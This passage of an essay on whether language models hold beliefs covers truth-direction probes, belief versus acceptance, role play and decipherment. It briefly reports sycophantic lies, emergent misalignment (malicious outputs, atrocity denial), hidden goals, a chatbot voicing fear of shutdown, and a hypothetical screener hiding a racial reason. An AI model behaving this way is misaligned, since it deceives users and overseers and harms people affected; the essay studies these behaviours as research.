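dollars, which is highest when *x* = *c*, so it pays to be honest. A chatbot can't receive the money, and might not want it. But a researcher can change a single number in one of its activations and see what it writes differently, which nobody can do to you.

Goldstein and Levinstein accept that agents which plan, write and debug software have eased the shortage of behaviour, although users set those agents' goals and each session starts from a blank slate. They consider instability the most serious problem, and access to the internals does not remove it. An internal state is hard to call a belief if it guides a model's behaviour under one wording of a question but not under another. They suggest two possible solutions. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and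 say things it doesn't believe. In the second case, what the model says would differ from what it represents internally, and researchers can look for that difference.

### The Othello board

The best-known success of this approach involves the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and a move can turn over the opponent's discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers left all games that began with one of them out of the training. The model continued those games equally well. The researchers then trained probes to tell from the model's activations alone whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were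 wrong 1.7% of the time.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model keeps track of the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the activations might contain only the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the position from the moves. To test whether the model used what the probe had found, Li and colleagues edited the activations. When they changed the pattern for a black disc on a square to the pattern for a white one, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This showed that the model was using that information, though later work suggests that some of its skill comes from a collection of rules of thumb.

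Those probes were small neural networks. Simpler probes, which only multiply each number in the activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, were much worse at telling black from white. They succeeded when Neel Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 when the disc on e4 belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A simple probe for black discs, trained on all turns, fails because the two cases cancel out. A probe trained only on Black's turns gets every disc right on those turns but every disc wrong on White's. A researcher using the first probe would report that the model doesn't represent the board, and one who tested the second only on Black's turns would report that the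 model represents the board by colour. Friedman and Duede use the Othello case to warn that researchers can easily project their own concepts onto a model.

### How researchers train and test a probe

To look for beliefs, researchers use the same tool with the labels "true" and "false". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure, mainly with a Llama model that has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation:

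1. They collect statements whose truth is beyond dispute, such as "The city of Paris is in France", along with false ones of the same form.
2. They run each statement through the model and save the activation at one layer, at the final full stop, where the model has had a chance to gather information from the whole sentence.
3. They subtract the average activation, which leaves a list of numbers *h* for each statement. They then find the list of weights *w* that best predicts the labels from the formula: probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*w*·*h*)). Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each number in *h* by its matching weight and adding up the results.
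4. They apply the finished probe to statements that played no part in training, first of the same kind and then of other kinds.

Researchers call *w* a "truth direction" because the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. A statement's score measures how far its activations lie along that direction. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for random guessing and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one.

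A high AUROC can make a probe sound more useful than it is. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction on Qwen3-32B and tested it on held-out statements in 15 models, where its median AUROC was 0.96. But at a threshold that accepted only 1% of the false statements as true, the probe typically recognised just half of the true ones.

### Four conditions for a belief

A probe that passes these tests has found an internal pattern that correlates with truth in the test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that the pattern should meet before anyone calls it a belief.

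| Condition | What would satisfy it | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer, such as which country Paris is in | The state is often wrong on those questions, and the model does well anyway |
| Coherence | "Paris is in France" scores high, "Paris is not in France" scores low, and rewording either makes no difference | Both sentences score high |
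| Uniformity | One method of decoding works for cities, numbers and job applicants | The method works for numbers and fails for cities, or needs turning upside down |
| Use | Pushing "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain | The same push changes the probe's score and nothing that the model writes |

The accuracy condition is related to the principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, which is closer to Lewis's version of the principle, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. Under an accuracy test, a reasonable but outdated belief about who is president would count against the model, so they test only on subjects where they are confident that the model should be right.

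Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. But many properties besides truth are coherent in this way, including "most Westerners believe it".

Uniformity is the most debatable of the four, because it is partly about our convenience. A system could track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, and still act sensibly on both. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a system would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single kind of state that we could find and read. They also accept that what counts as uniform depends on the decoder. In the Othello case, the board looks irregular to a simple probe for black discs but perfectly regular to a probe for "mine".

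### The search for a truth direction

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The classifiers were highly accurate, but the sentences were all affirmative. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the classifiers had trained on some other negated sentences. Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a method that searches the activations for a coherent pattern without using labels, but it also failed when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences using negation.

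Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then produced better evidence that large models separate true and false statements along a straight line. In one test, they trained probes on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than"), and the probes were right 97% of the time on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks this result with a classifier that receives only the wording of the sentences. The classifier was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, so the probes weren't relying on the choice of words.

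Probes did poorly on a narrower test in the same recheck, which trained them only on "larger than" sentences and tested them on "smaller than" sentences. The probe for a model with 13 billion weights was right 7% of the time, and the probe for a model with 70 billion weights was right 55% of the time. A probe that is wrong as consistently as the first one has learned something other than truth, and it would get this result if it had learned to detect whether the first number in a sentence is the larger one.

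In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models have two directions related to truth. One, *t*ᴳ, separates true from false in general. The other, *t*ᴾ, separates them in opposite ways depending on the sentence's polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. In their account a statement's activation is roughly

*μ* + *τt*ᴳ + *τpt*ᴾ,

where *μ* is the average for sentences of that kind, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In affirmative sentences *p* is always +1, so a probe trained on them can't tell the two directions apart and will learn something like *t*ᴳ + *t*ᴾ. A true negated sentence lies at *t*ᴳ − *t*ᴾ from its average. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe gives it a score of

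(*t*ᴳ + *t*ᴾ)·(*t*ᴳ − *t*ᴾ) = |*t*ᴳ|² − |*t*ᴾ|².

The probe will therefore work on negated sentences if the general direction is stronger, and get them backwards if the polarity direction is stronger. This is the same mistake as in the Othello case, with negated sentences in place of White's turns.

The balance between the two directions changes across the model's layers. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 of their Llama model, the polarity direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. A probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities classifies them almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on the negated versions is near 0 between layers 4 and 10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounts for about a third. In the middle layers the general direction dominates, and a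 probe trained the same way handles negation well. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing, which favours coherence as long as researchers probe late enough layers.

The evidence for uniformity is weaker. Truth about a single fact shows up in the early to middle layers, while truth about sums such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" shows up later. Probes also transfer much less well to statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, where the model has to keep a count. Some variation between layers is to be expected, because a model can't represent whether such a statement is true until it has done the counting. The poor transfer between tasks is stronger evidence against uniformity.

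In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on others. Probes trained on any one of definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics worked well on the other four. They failed almost completely (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which a model dropped its original answer to a science question, right or wrong, to match a user who claimed to be an expert. Training on every kind of statement and lie at once produced a probe that worked on all of them. A general truth direction therefore exists, in the sense that one set of weights can separate all the examples, but training only on facts wouldn't find it. Nor would anyone know whether it covers a kind of lie missing from the training set.

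In the same experiments, the direction that best satisfies uniformity surprisingly has the weakest evidence of use. On about 1,000 factual questions, Ying and colleagues measured the gap between the log-probabilities that a smaller Llama model gave to the right answer and to a wrong one. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, and a test made up entirely of factual questions favours directions learned from facts. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a blend of specific ones, and that the model's answers depend only on the specific ones. In that case the probe would work well for monitoring a model, but the direction it reads would not itself be a belief.

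### Believing a claim or accepting it

Friedman and Duede object that current probes can't tell acceptance from belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman described acceptance in 1992 as treating a claim as settled enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, building her case on that claim and drawing conclusions from it without believing it. What a model accepts will, like what it believes, influence its output, be fairly coherent and cover many subjects, so a state of acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

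A related doubt concerns the label "true". Researchers can only train a probe on sentences they are sure about, and they are usually sure because the experts agree. "True" and "widely believed by experts" then apply to the same training sentences, so those sentences can't be used to tell whether the probe detects truth or expert agreement.

The results on fiction illustrate the first worry. A probe trained on facts about the world also gives a high score to "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which most people accept when discussing the novel but don't believe as history. A representationalist can answer that the model treats the sentence as short for "In the novel, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true.

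Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the situation. A belief changes with the evidence but stays much the same across contexts. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, so a lawyer who insists on her client's innocence in court might not lend him her car. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the context in this way in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They first told Google's Gemma 3 model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. The share of general questions it got right fell from 99% to 12%, and false answers moved to the "factual" side of the researchers' probe.

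They then retrained the probe so that opposite day no longer fooled it, and replayed longer conversations in which the model appeared to claim that it was conscious, or to teach the spiritual power of chakras. The model's representations of general science facts hardly changed, but those of the topic under discussion reversed, so that the probe now scored false answers about chakras as factual. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model over whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun produced very little change.

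If the probe detects beliefs, the model's beliefs change every time the other copy speaks. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that the model is playing a role. If they are right, the probe was detecting something closer to acceptance than to belief, at least on those topics.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined probes with two tests of behaviour. They had a Llama model play 15 historical characters and gave it claims that each character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the view, held by Darwin's contemporaries, that a substance called the ether carries light. With the probes, they measured how far training had raised the scores of these claims, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In the first behavioural test, they made the model assert a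 claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In the second, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

They compared three kinds of training. The lightest used 300 question-and-answer pairs in the character's voice. Open Character Training, a more thorough method, starts from a written account of the character's outlook and also trains the model to describe itself. The third, which didn't involve historical characters, produced "emergent misalignment", in which training on bad material about one narrow subject, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious on other subjects too.

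| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The false claims in the last row were different, and the rise of 0.28 is for those that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, but the contrast with the first row is still striking. The lightly trained models spoke fluently in character and gave up the character's errors when challenged, often without dropping the role. They weren't simply giving in to pressure, because 65% of the time they stood by true claims that the character shared. They behaved like someone who has accepted a claim for the sake of a performance, whereas the misaligned model behaved more as if it had come to believe what it said.

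The probe and the models' behaviour agree much less closely on individual claims. In the lightly trained models, claims with a truth score one standard deviation below average held up under challenge about 7% of the time, and claims one standard deviation above average held up about 27% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe might track how likely or how coherent a statement is.

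The two studies are hard to reconcile. Role-play reversed Gemma's representations but barely changed Llama's. Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations in which the model had seemingly committed to a position, and read the activations at its own "yes" or "no". Sturgeon and colleagues mostly used a short description of the character and put the statements in the user's message, although they got similar results with the statements in the model's own reply. The models and subjects also differed, and a study would need to vary one of these factors at a time to show which of them matter.

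### Tests that could separate the two

Neither study varied the practical stakes, which is the classic test for acceptance. Suppose an engineer tells the taxi agent to treat the short road as blocked when it plans today's trips. Later, a cyclist asks the agent whether the road is open, and then a passenger in labour needs the quickest way to the hospital. An agent that believes the road is blocked will tell the cyclist so and take the long road with the passenger, but will drop the belief if it sees footage of an empty road. An agent that merely accepts the claim will plan around the road as instructed, but may tell the cyclist that it is open. Researchers could use the same probe to score "the short road is blocked" in each situation. If the agent believes the claim, the score should stay the same when only the stakes change, and fall when the agent sees evidence that the road is open.

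To tell whether a probe detects truth or expert opinion, researchers need to test it on claims about which no expert has a view. Belinda Li and colleagues came close in 2021, when they trained probes to decode facts about a miniature world, such as whether a key was in a chest, from the activations of a network given a description of it. No expert has a view about that key, but they trained the probes on the miniature world itself. A harder test would be to train a probe on encyclopaedia facts and apply it, unchanged, to the key. If it still worked, expert opinion would no longer explain its success.

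The representationalist can reply that Friedman and Duede have found a fault in today's probes, not in the idea of internal beliefs. If believing and accepting lead to different behaviour, something inside the model must differ between them, and a probe trained on examples of each might find it. Some encouragement comes from Sturgeon and colleagues, who trained a separate probe to distinguish false claims a character would have endorsed from those the character would have rejected. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. So the model represents what Darwin would say differently from what is true, and a simple probe can detect the difference.

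I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it concedes something to the behavioural view.

To train a probe to distinguish belief from mere acceptance, researchers need examples of each, and at present they can identify these only from the model's behaviour. Once tests of the taxi agent's behaviour have shown which state is which, an engineer could use the probe to check for the same state in situations that nobody has staged, as long as the agent represents those situations in the same way. The failure on sycophantic lies suggests that it might not.

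### From a probe to a log

Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A logging system would take in facts about a model's computation, and about its surroundings where they matter, and produce a running list of the model's attitudes. He borrows a format for the entries from Lewis, in which a subject believes or desires, to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a given sentence expresses. Chalmers would add other attitudes, such as supposing. An ideal log would also link each attitude to the reasons for it and the mechanism that produced it. If a model screening job applicants rejected someone because of their race but wrote that the applicant lacked experience, a log of its reasons would expose the discrepancy.

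No log of a system's beliefs could be complete, because it may have infinitely many stored beliefs, just as a person who believes there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or letting people search for the ones they care about.

Probes fall well short of this, because a standard probe detects only what a researcher thought to look for. Jiahai Feng and colleagues eased this restriction in 2024 by probing for the parts of a proposition. One probe finds names in the activations, another finds countries, and a third identifies which name goes with which country. Together they can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, even though no one trained a probe for that claim. The method still covers only the types of fact that its designers built in.

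Attitudes other than belief are harder to locate. Researchers can label hundreds of sentences about cities as true or false without knowing anything about the model. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need lists of goals the model has and goals it lacks, but when a model might have hidden goals, they don't yet know which goals belong on which list.

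## The view that belief should not be ascribed at all, or not yet

If researchers can't yet list a model's goals, representationalists conclude that they need better probes. Others think that nobody should ascribe beliefs or goals to a model, or at least not yet, but their reasons differ. A philosopher of language may argue that a model's sentences mean nothing and so can't express a belief. Someone who has watched a chatbot change personality may say that any beliefs belong to the character it is playing. A few philosophers doubt that even people have beliefs. A cautious engineer may accept that models have beliefs but insist that we can't say which ones until someone has read the model's internal code. A result that satisfies the engineer may not persuade the philosopher of language, so each argument needs its own test.

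### Sentences without a speaker

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue for the claim in their title from two premises: that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

In Hattangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that is what she means. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If they are right, her intention settled what "bat" meant, although her listeners could not have guessed it.

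The same goes for "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." "She" could be either woman, and only the speaker's intention determines which. Words with no obvious ambiguity also depend on the speaker's intention, because any string of sounds could mean anything under some convention. A "boot" is footwear in Canada and can be part of a car in Britain, so a speaker who says there is something in the boot must be following one convention or the other.

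This seems to ask too much of small children, who talk perfectly well without thinking about conventions. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that the intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal, even if she couldn't explain this. They give several reasons for thinking that a language model has nothing similar:

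- The software cuts text into tokens for efficiency, and these often don't match the units that carry meaning.
- The token "bat" gets the same list of numbers in both senses.
- Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it records that its numbers stand for words.
- Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together.

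The point about "bat" is true only of the network's initial embedding. Each layer then mixes in information from the rest of the text, so the activation at "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This makes the second premise testable by Hattangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit intentions. Researchers could look for one activation pattern that goes with the animal and another that goes with the equipment, then swap them partway through a sentence. If the model's continuation switched to the other meaning, that would suggest the model has something like Sita's two concepts.

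Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that nothing makes the pattern stand for an animal, because any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. But so does the firing of Sita's neurons. The obvious difference is that Sita has encountered bats. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss this older objection under the name "symbol grounding", but Hattangadi and Schoubye present their argument as independent of it.

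Even if their argument that models' outputs are meaningless succeeds, it gives little independent reason to deny that models have beliefs. One of its premises is that models lack the relevant attitudes, so using its conclusion to show that they lack attitudes would be circular. Belief also doesn't require meaning anything by words, since a dog can believe that its dinner is in the bowl.

### Meaning from outside the speaker

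Semantic externalists reject the first premise because they think what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, since Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him, because she got the name from people who use it to refer to him. Language models also got their words from people who used them meaningfully, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that models can refer to things too.

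Hattangadi and Schoubye respond with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when they call the aardvark. To borrow a name, you have to intend to use it as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this reply, saying that any such intention would be very slight and that they know of no clear argument that a model couldn't have it.

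Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's account of reference does not require intentions. On their account, a system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that the main source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer, in which case a bank's chatbot that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. The objection works against the theory as stated, but Cappelen and Dever could amend it to include information in the prompt, which would presumably contain the customer's file.

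Others compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but still produces a meaningful copy of a book. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves its input, whereas a model responds only to statistics. If people had written the same texts but meant very different things by them, a model trained on those texts would have learned the same weights and given the same answers. Externalists can accept this, because they think the answers would then have meant different things. People who meant different things would also probably not have written the same texts, since what people write depends so much on what they want to say.

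Externalism makes it harder to read beliefs from activations alone, because the same activations could be about different things in different surroundings. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings or, where these aren't available, settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He thinks little explanatory power would be lost.

Hattangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn from chatbots. They compare a chatbot's output to an ant's trail that happens to spell an English sentence. A reader can't help giving the trail a meaning, and in doing so pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning". *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) also treats conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

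### The actor and the character

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. In 2023 he and two colleagues proposed role play as a better way to understand chatbots. On this view, a chatbot that writes that it is afraid of being switched off is playing a character who is afraid. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) asked whether it could ever make sense to describe such agents as conscious.

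If the model is only playing a character, either the character has the beliefs or nobody does. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that no lasting character exists. Ten exchanges in one conversation might run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres, connected only by the transcript.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the character plausibly does have beliefs. They start with a case in which a character doesn't. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. You could predict the game by assuming that the Queen wants order at court, but you could predict it equally well by assuming that Roberta wants to keep the game going and knows what the Queen is like. The second explanation needs two minds instead of four, and it still works when the players stop to argue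 about the rules, so the Queen has no mind of her own.

Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta, because several models may contribute to one character, and outside the chat format a model often produces text that makes no sense as a person's behaviour. They also deny that the user is simply imagining a companion, as Chuck does in *Cast Away* when he befriends a volleyball called Wilson. Two users who disagree about whether a chatbot's character will refuse a request can make the request and see, whereas two castaways would have no way to settle a disagreement about Wilson's opinions. Keeling and Street locate the character's mind in the conversation, where it can survive a change of data centre, much as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives when one man after another takes over the role. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language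 Models*, likewise thinks that we talk to virtual entities tied to particular conversations.

Keeling and Street rely on Dennett's view that to have beliefs is to show the right patterns, and they offer only a plausibility argument. Their case would be much weaker if a model had opinions that stayed the same whichever character it played, because there would then be a Roberta behind the characters. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in 40 stories, then replayed the decisions without the character's description to see what each model would do by itself. It concluded that the description determines who the character is, while the model determines how far the character will go. The model therefore contributes something of its own, but a tendency to go to extremes isn't a belief.

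The historical role-play experiments offer more direct evidence. When Sturgeon and colleagues only described a character in the prompt, their Llama model answered every question about its name, birthplace and era in character, but its internal truth scores barely changed. The lightly trained models often dropped Darwin's errors while still speaking as Darwin, and a model that does this seems to have views of its own. Keeling and Street could reply that those views belong to the model's default assistant character. Researchers could test this by looking for the same truth scores in a model not yet trained as an assistant.

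More thorough training makes it harder to distinguish the model from the character it plays. After Open Character Training, the Llama model was 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original to deny true claims about the modern world. At that point, saying that only the character disbelieves those claims tells us little about what the model will do.

### Doubts about belief itself

Paul Churchland's argument applies to people as well as machines. His *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) treats everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory, which he calls folk psychology. One of its laws is that anyone who fears that something is true wants it to be false. Folk psychology has the same structure as a theory in physics, except that it relates people to propositions rather than objects to numbers (such as a mass of five kilograms).

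Theories can be false, and Paul Churchland thinks folk psychology has a terrible record. He argues that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how someone catches a fly ball on the run. It can't explain how infants learn, because forming and storing beliefs is one of the skills they have to acquire. People once used it to explain the wind and the sea, and have since had to limit it to people and other higher animals. Even its account of them has hardly improved since Sophocles. Churchland expects a finished neuroscience to replace folk psychology, including the concept of belief. Patricia Churchland has also stressed how crude folk psychology's terms are.

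On this argument, applying folk psychology to chatbots extends a failing theory to systems unlike the people it was designed for. Accurate predictions wouldn't change Churchland's mind, since he grants that folk psychology is remarkably good at predicting people. He would want its categories to match what researchers find inside the system and to lead to new discoveries. The evidence from probes is mixed by that standard. The Othello model's internal board matches our description of the game well. But the general truth direction in Llama didn't steer the model's answers in the expected way, a failure that an eliminativist might have predicted.

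In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel gives the best reason to doubt that such findings could abolish belief. He compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, so extraverts would still exist if neuroscientists found no extraversion circuit. He also imagines two friends with all the same dispositions but different internal architectures, so that one believes that plaid dungarees are hideous and the other only "schmelieves" it. We would want a word for what the two have in common, and we would soon use it as we now use "belief". If Schwitzgebel is right, Churchland's argument counts only against those who treat belief as a hypothesis about internal machinery, as representationalists do.

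Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories, but expects something close to "model" and "goal" to remain. A full account of a system's algorithm might predict everything the system does and still be too complicated for people to understand. It would also not explain why the system acted as it did.

### Waiting for a translation

The engineer who says "not yet" has a good reason to be more careful with models than with people, because a model trained on human writing will sound like a believer whether or not it is one. Looking inside the model doesn't yet settle the question. Chalmers is hopeful about this work, but says there is a long way to go before methods that find concepts in activations can show how those concepts combine into propositions. It isn't obvious that these methods detect goals or probabilities at all.

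But we routinely ascribe beliefs to one another, and nobody has read the code of the human brain either. Even Churchland thinks it is reasonable to believe in other minds, because that hypothesis explains people's behaviour better than its rivals do. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice also gives us some grounds, which further evidence could overturn, for ascribing undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to language models, though we should be more cautious about consciousness.

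The engineer can answer that long experience supports inferring people's beliefs from what they say, while the same inference is known to fail with models that are playing a role. That justifies asking for more evidence about a model, but not waiting until someone has read its whole internal code. If a model names Paris as the capital of France however we word the question, relies on this when planning a trip, and keeps its answer when a user insists on Lyon, we have decent evidence for that one belief, even if we can't read most of the model's activations.

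A good enough translation would, in principle, refute the engineer's position. But the engineer has to say in advance what would count as good enough. Otherwise, even a successful translation could be dismissed as incomplete.

### Belief with an asterisk

Some philosophers try to keep the useful part of the vocabulary of belief without claiming that the system has a mind. Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. A thermostat can have them, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70.

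Schwitzgebel proposes "belief\*", pronounced with the asterisk if anyone remembers. A model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it:

- consistently says so when asked;
- often says so when the fact is relevant to something else;
- rarely denies it or professes ignorance;
- draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- keeps doing all this until it receives evidence to the contrary.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt and concluded the answer was cobalt. He doubts that a model this inconsistent has any belief\* on the matter. He reserves "belief" without the asterisk for systems that also have the right conscious experiences, and thinks a system with none could be a borderline believer at best.

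Chalmers has since introduced "quasi-belief", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that interpretivists define belief itself this way, whereas Chalmers is only stipulating what a new word means. One can therefore say that Claude quasi-desires to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists without taking a position on whether it desires anything.

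In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita finds such explanations hollow. He worries that the psychological words will still mislead people, and that researchers who use them could miss states unique to AI systems. He proposes two neutral labels instead. In a "K-state", which resembles knowledge, the system uses stored information to produce an output in response to a query. A "B-state" resembles belief and adds a certainty between 0 and 1. These labels avoid the associations of "belief", but they also lose the important distinction between playing a role and believing. If a model playing Darwin and a model that has come to believe in the ether gave the same answer with the same certainty, DeVita's diagram would show the same B-state for both.

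The weaker vocabulary settles some arguments. Two people who disagree about machine minds can agree that the taxi agent believes\* the short road is blocked, and both will expect it to take the long one. Chalmers thinks much of the remaining dispute is about words, because people use different notions of belief. Yet many disagreements about belief also arise for belief\*. We still have to decide whether a belief\* in the ether belongs to the model or to Darwin. A lawyer who accepts her client's innocence only for the length of a trial could meet most of Schwitzgebel's conditions during it. Churchland could object that belief\* is as poor a scientific category as belief. Choosing a different word also cannot settle whether a system is conscious, which may matter a great deal for how we should treat it.

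Ascribing belief\* instead of belief helps even less when nobody can read the model's text. Schwitzgebel's conditions depend on what a model says, denies and infers, so we can apply them only where we already know what its words mean. Hattangadi and Schoubye could accept the conditions and add that readers supply the meaning themselves. This point makes little practical difference when a model answers in plain English. But nobody can tell what o3 was asserting in its "disclaim disclaim" line, or whether it was asserting anything. An interpreter would have to work out what the line means, and have some way to show that this interpretation is right, before ascribing even a belief\* based on it.

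## How a decipherment is proved or refuted

Codebreakers and archaeologists had to show that their readings were right long before anyone tried to interpret AI output such as "disclaim disclaim". A clever person can find some meaning in nearly any short text, so a reading can make sense and still be wrong. Codebreakers have a formula for how much text they need before a sensible reading is likely to be right. Archaeologists seldom have that much text, so they have had to look for other evidence. In their most famous success, that evidence was a clay tablet that was still underground when the decipherer proposed his solution.

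### How much text is enough

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much coded text an eavesdropper needs before only one reading is likely to make sense. He called this length the unicity distance. It grows with the number of possible keys and shrinks as the language becomes more predictable.

A substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another one throughout the message. The key is the list of replacements. There are 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1), or about 4 × 10²⁶. If the key is picked at random, an eavesdropper starts out missing log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits of information, equivalent to the results of about 88 coin tosses.

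Each letter she intercepts reduces what she is missing, because English is predictable. If every string of letters were equally likely, a letter would carry log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits. But a *u* almost always follows a *q*, and most strings of letters aren't words, so about three quarters of that capacity is redundant. A wrong key has to turn the coded text into something that obeys all of these habits, which gets harder as the text gets longer. Each letter therefore removes about 0.75 × 4.7 ≈ 3.5 bits of her uncertainty about the key. For |*K*| equally likely keys, an alphabet of |*P*| letters and a language with redundancy *R*, the unicity distance is

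*n* ≈ log₂|*K*| / (*R* · log₂|*P*|),

which for the English substitution cipher gives

88.4 / (0.75 × 4.7) ≈ 25 letters.

The University of Miami's *Unicity Distance* derives the same figure and treats it as a lower bound on the amount of text needed. Shannon estimated about 27 letters and reported that experiments put the figure between 20 and 30. With 30 letters there was nearly always only one solution, while with 20 it was usually easy to find several.

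Five letters of coded text are far too few to prove a decipherment. If the coded text is WNAIW and the cipher is a simple substitution, the message must begin and end with the same letter, so it could be RIVER, EAGLE or TREAT. A Vigenère cipher allows even more readings. Its key is a series of letters, each of which says how many places to shift the matching letter of the message (A for none, B for one, and so on). The key FFFEF turns RIVER into WNAIW, and ANHEF turns WATER into WNAIW. For any five letters, there is a key that turns them into WNAIW.

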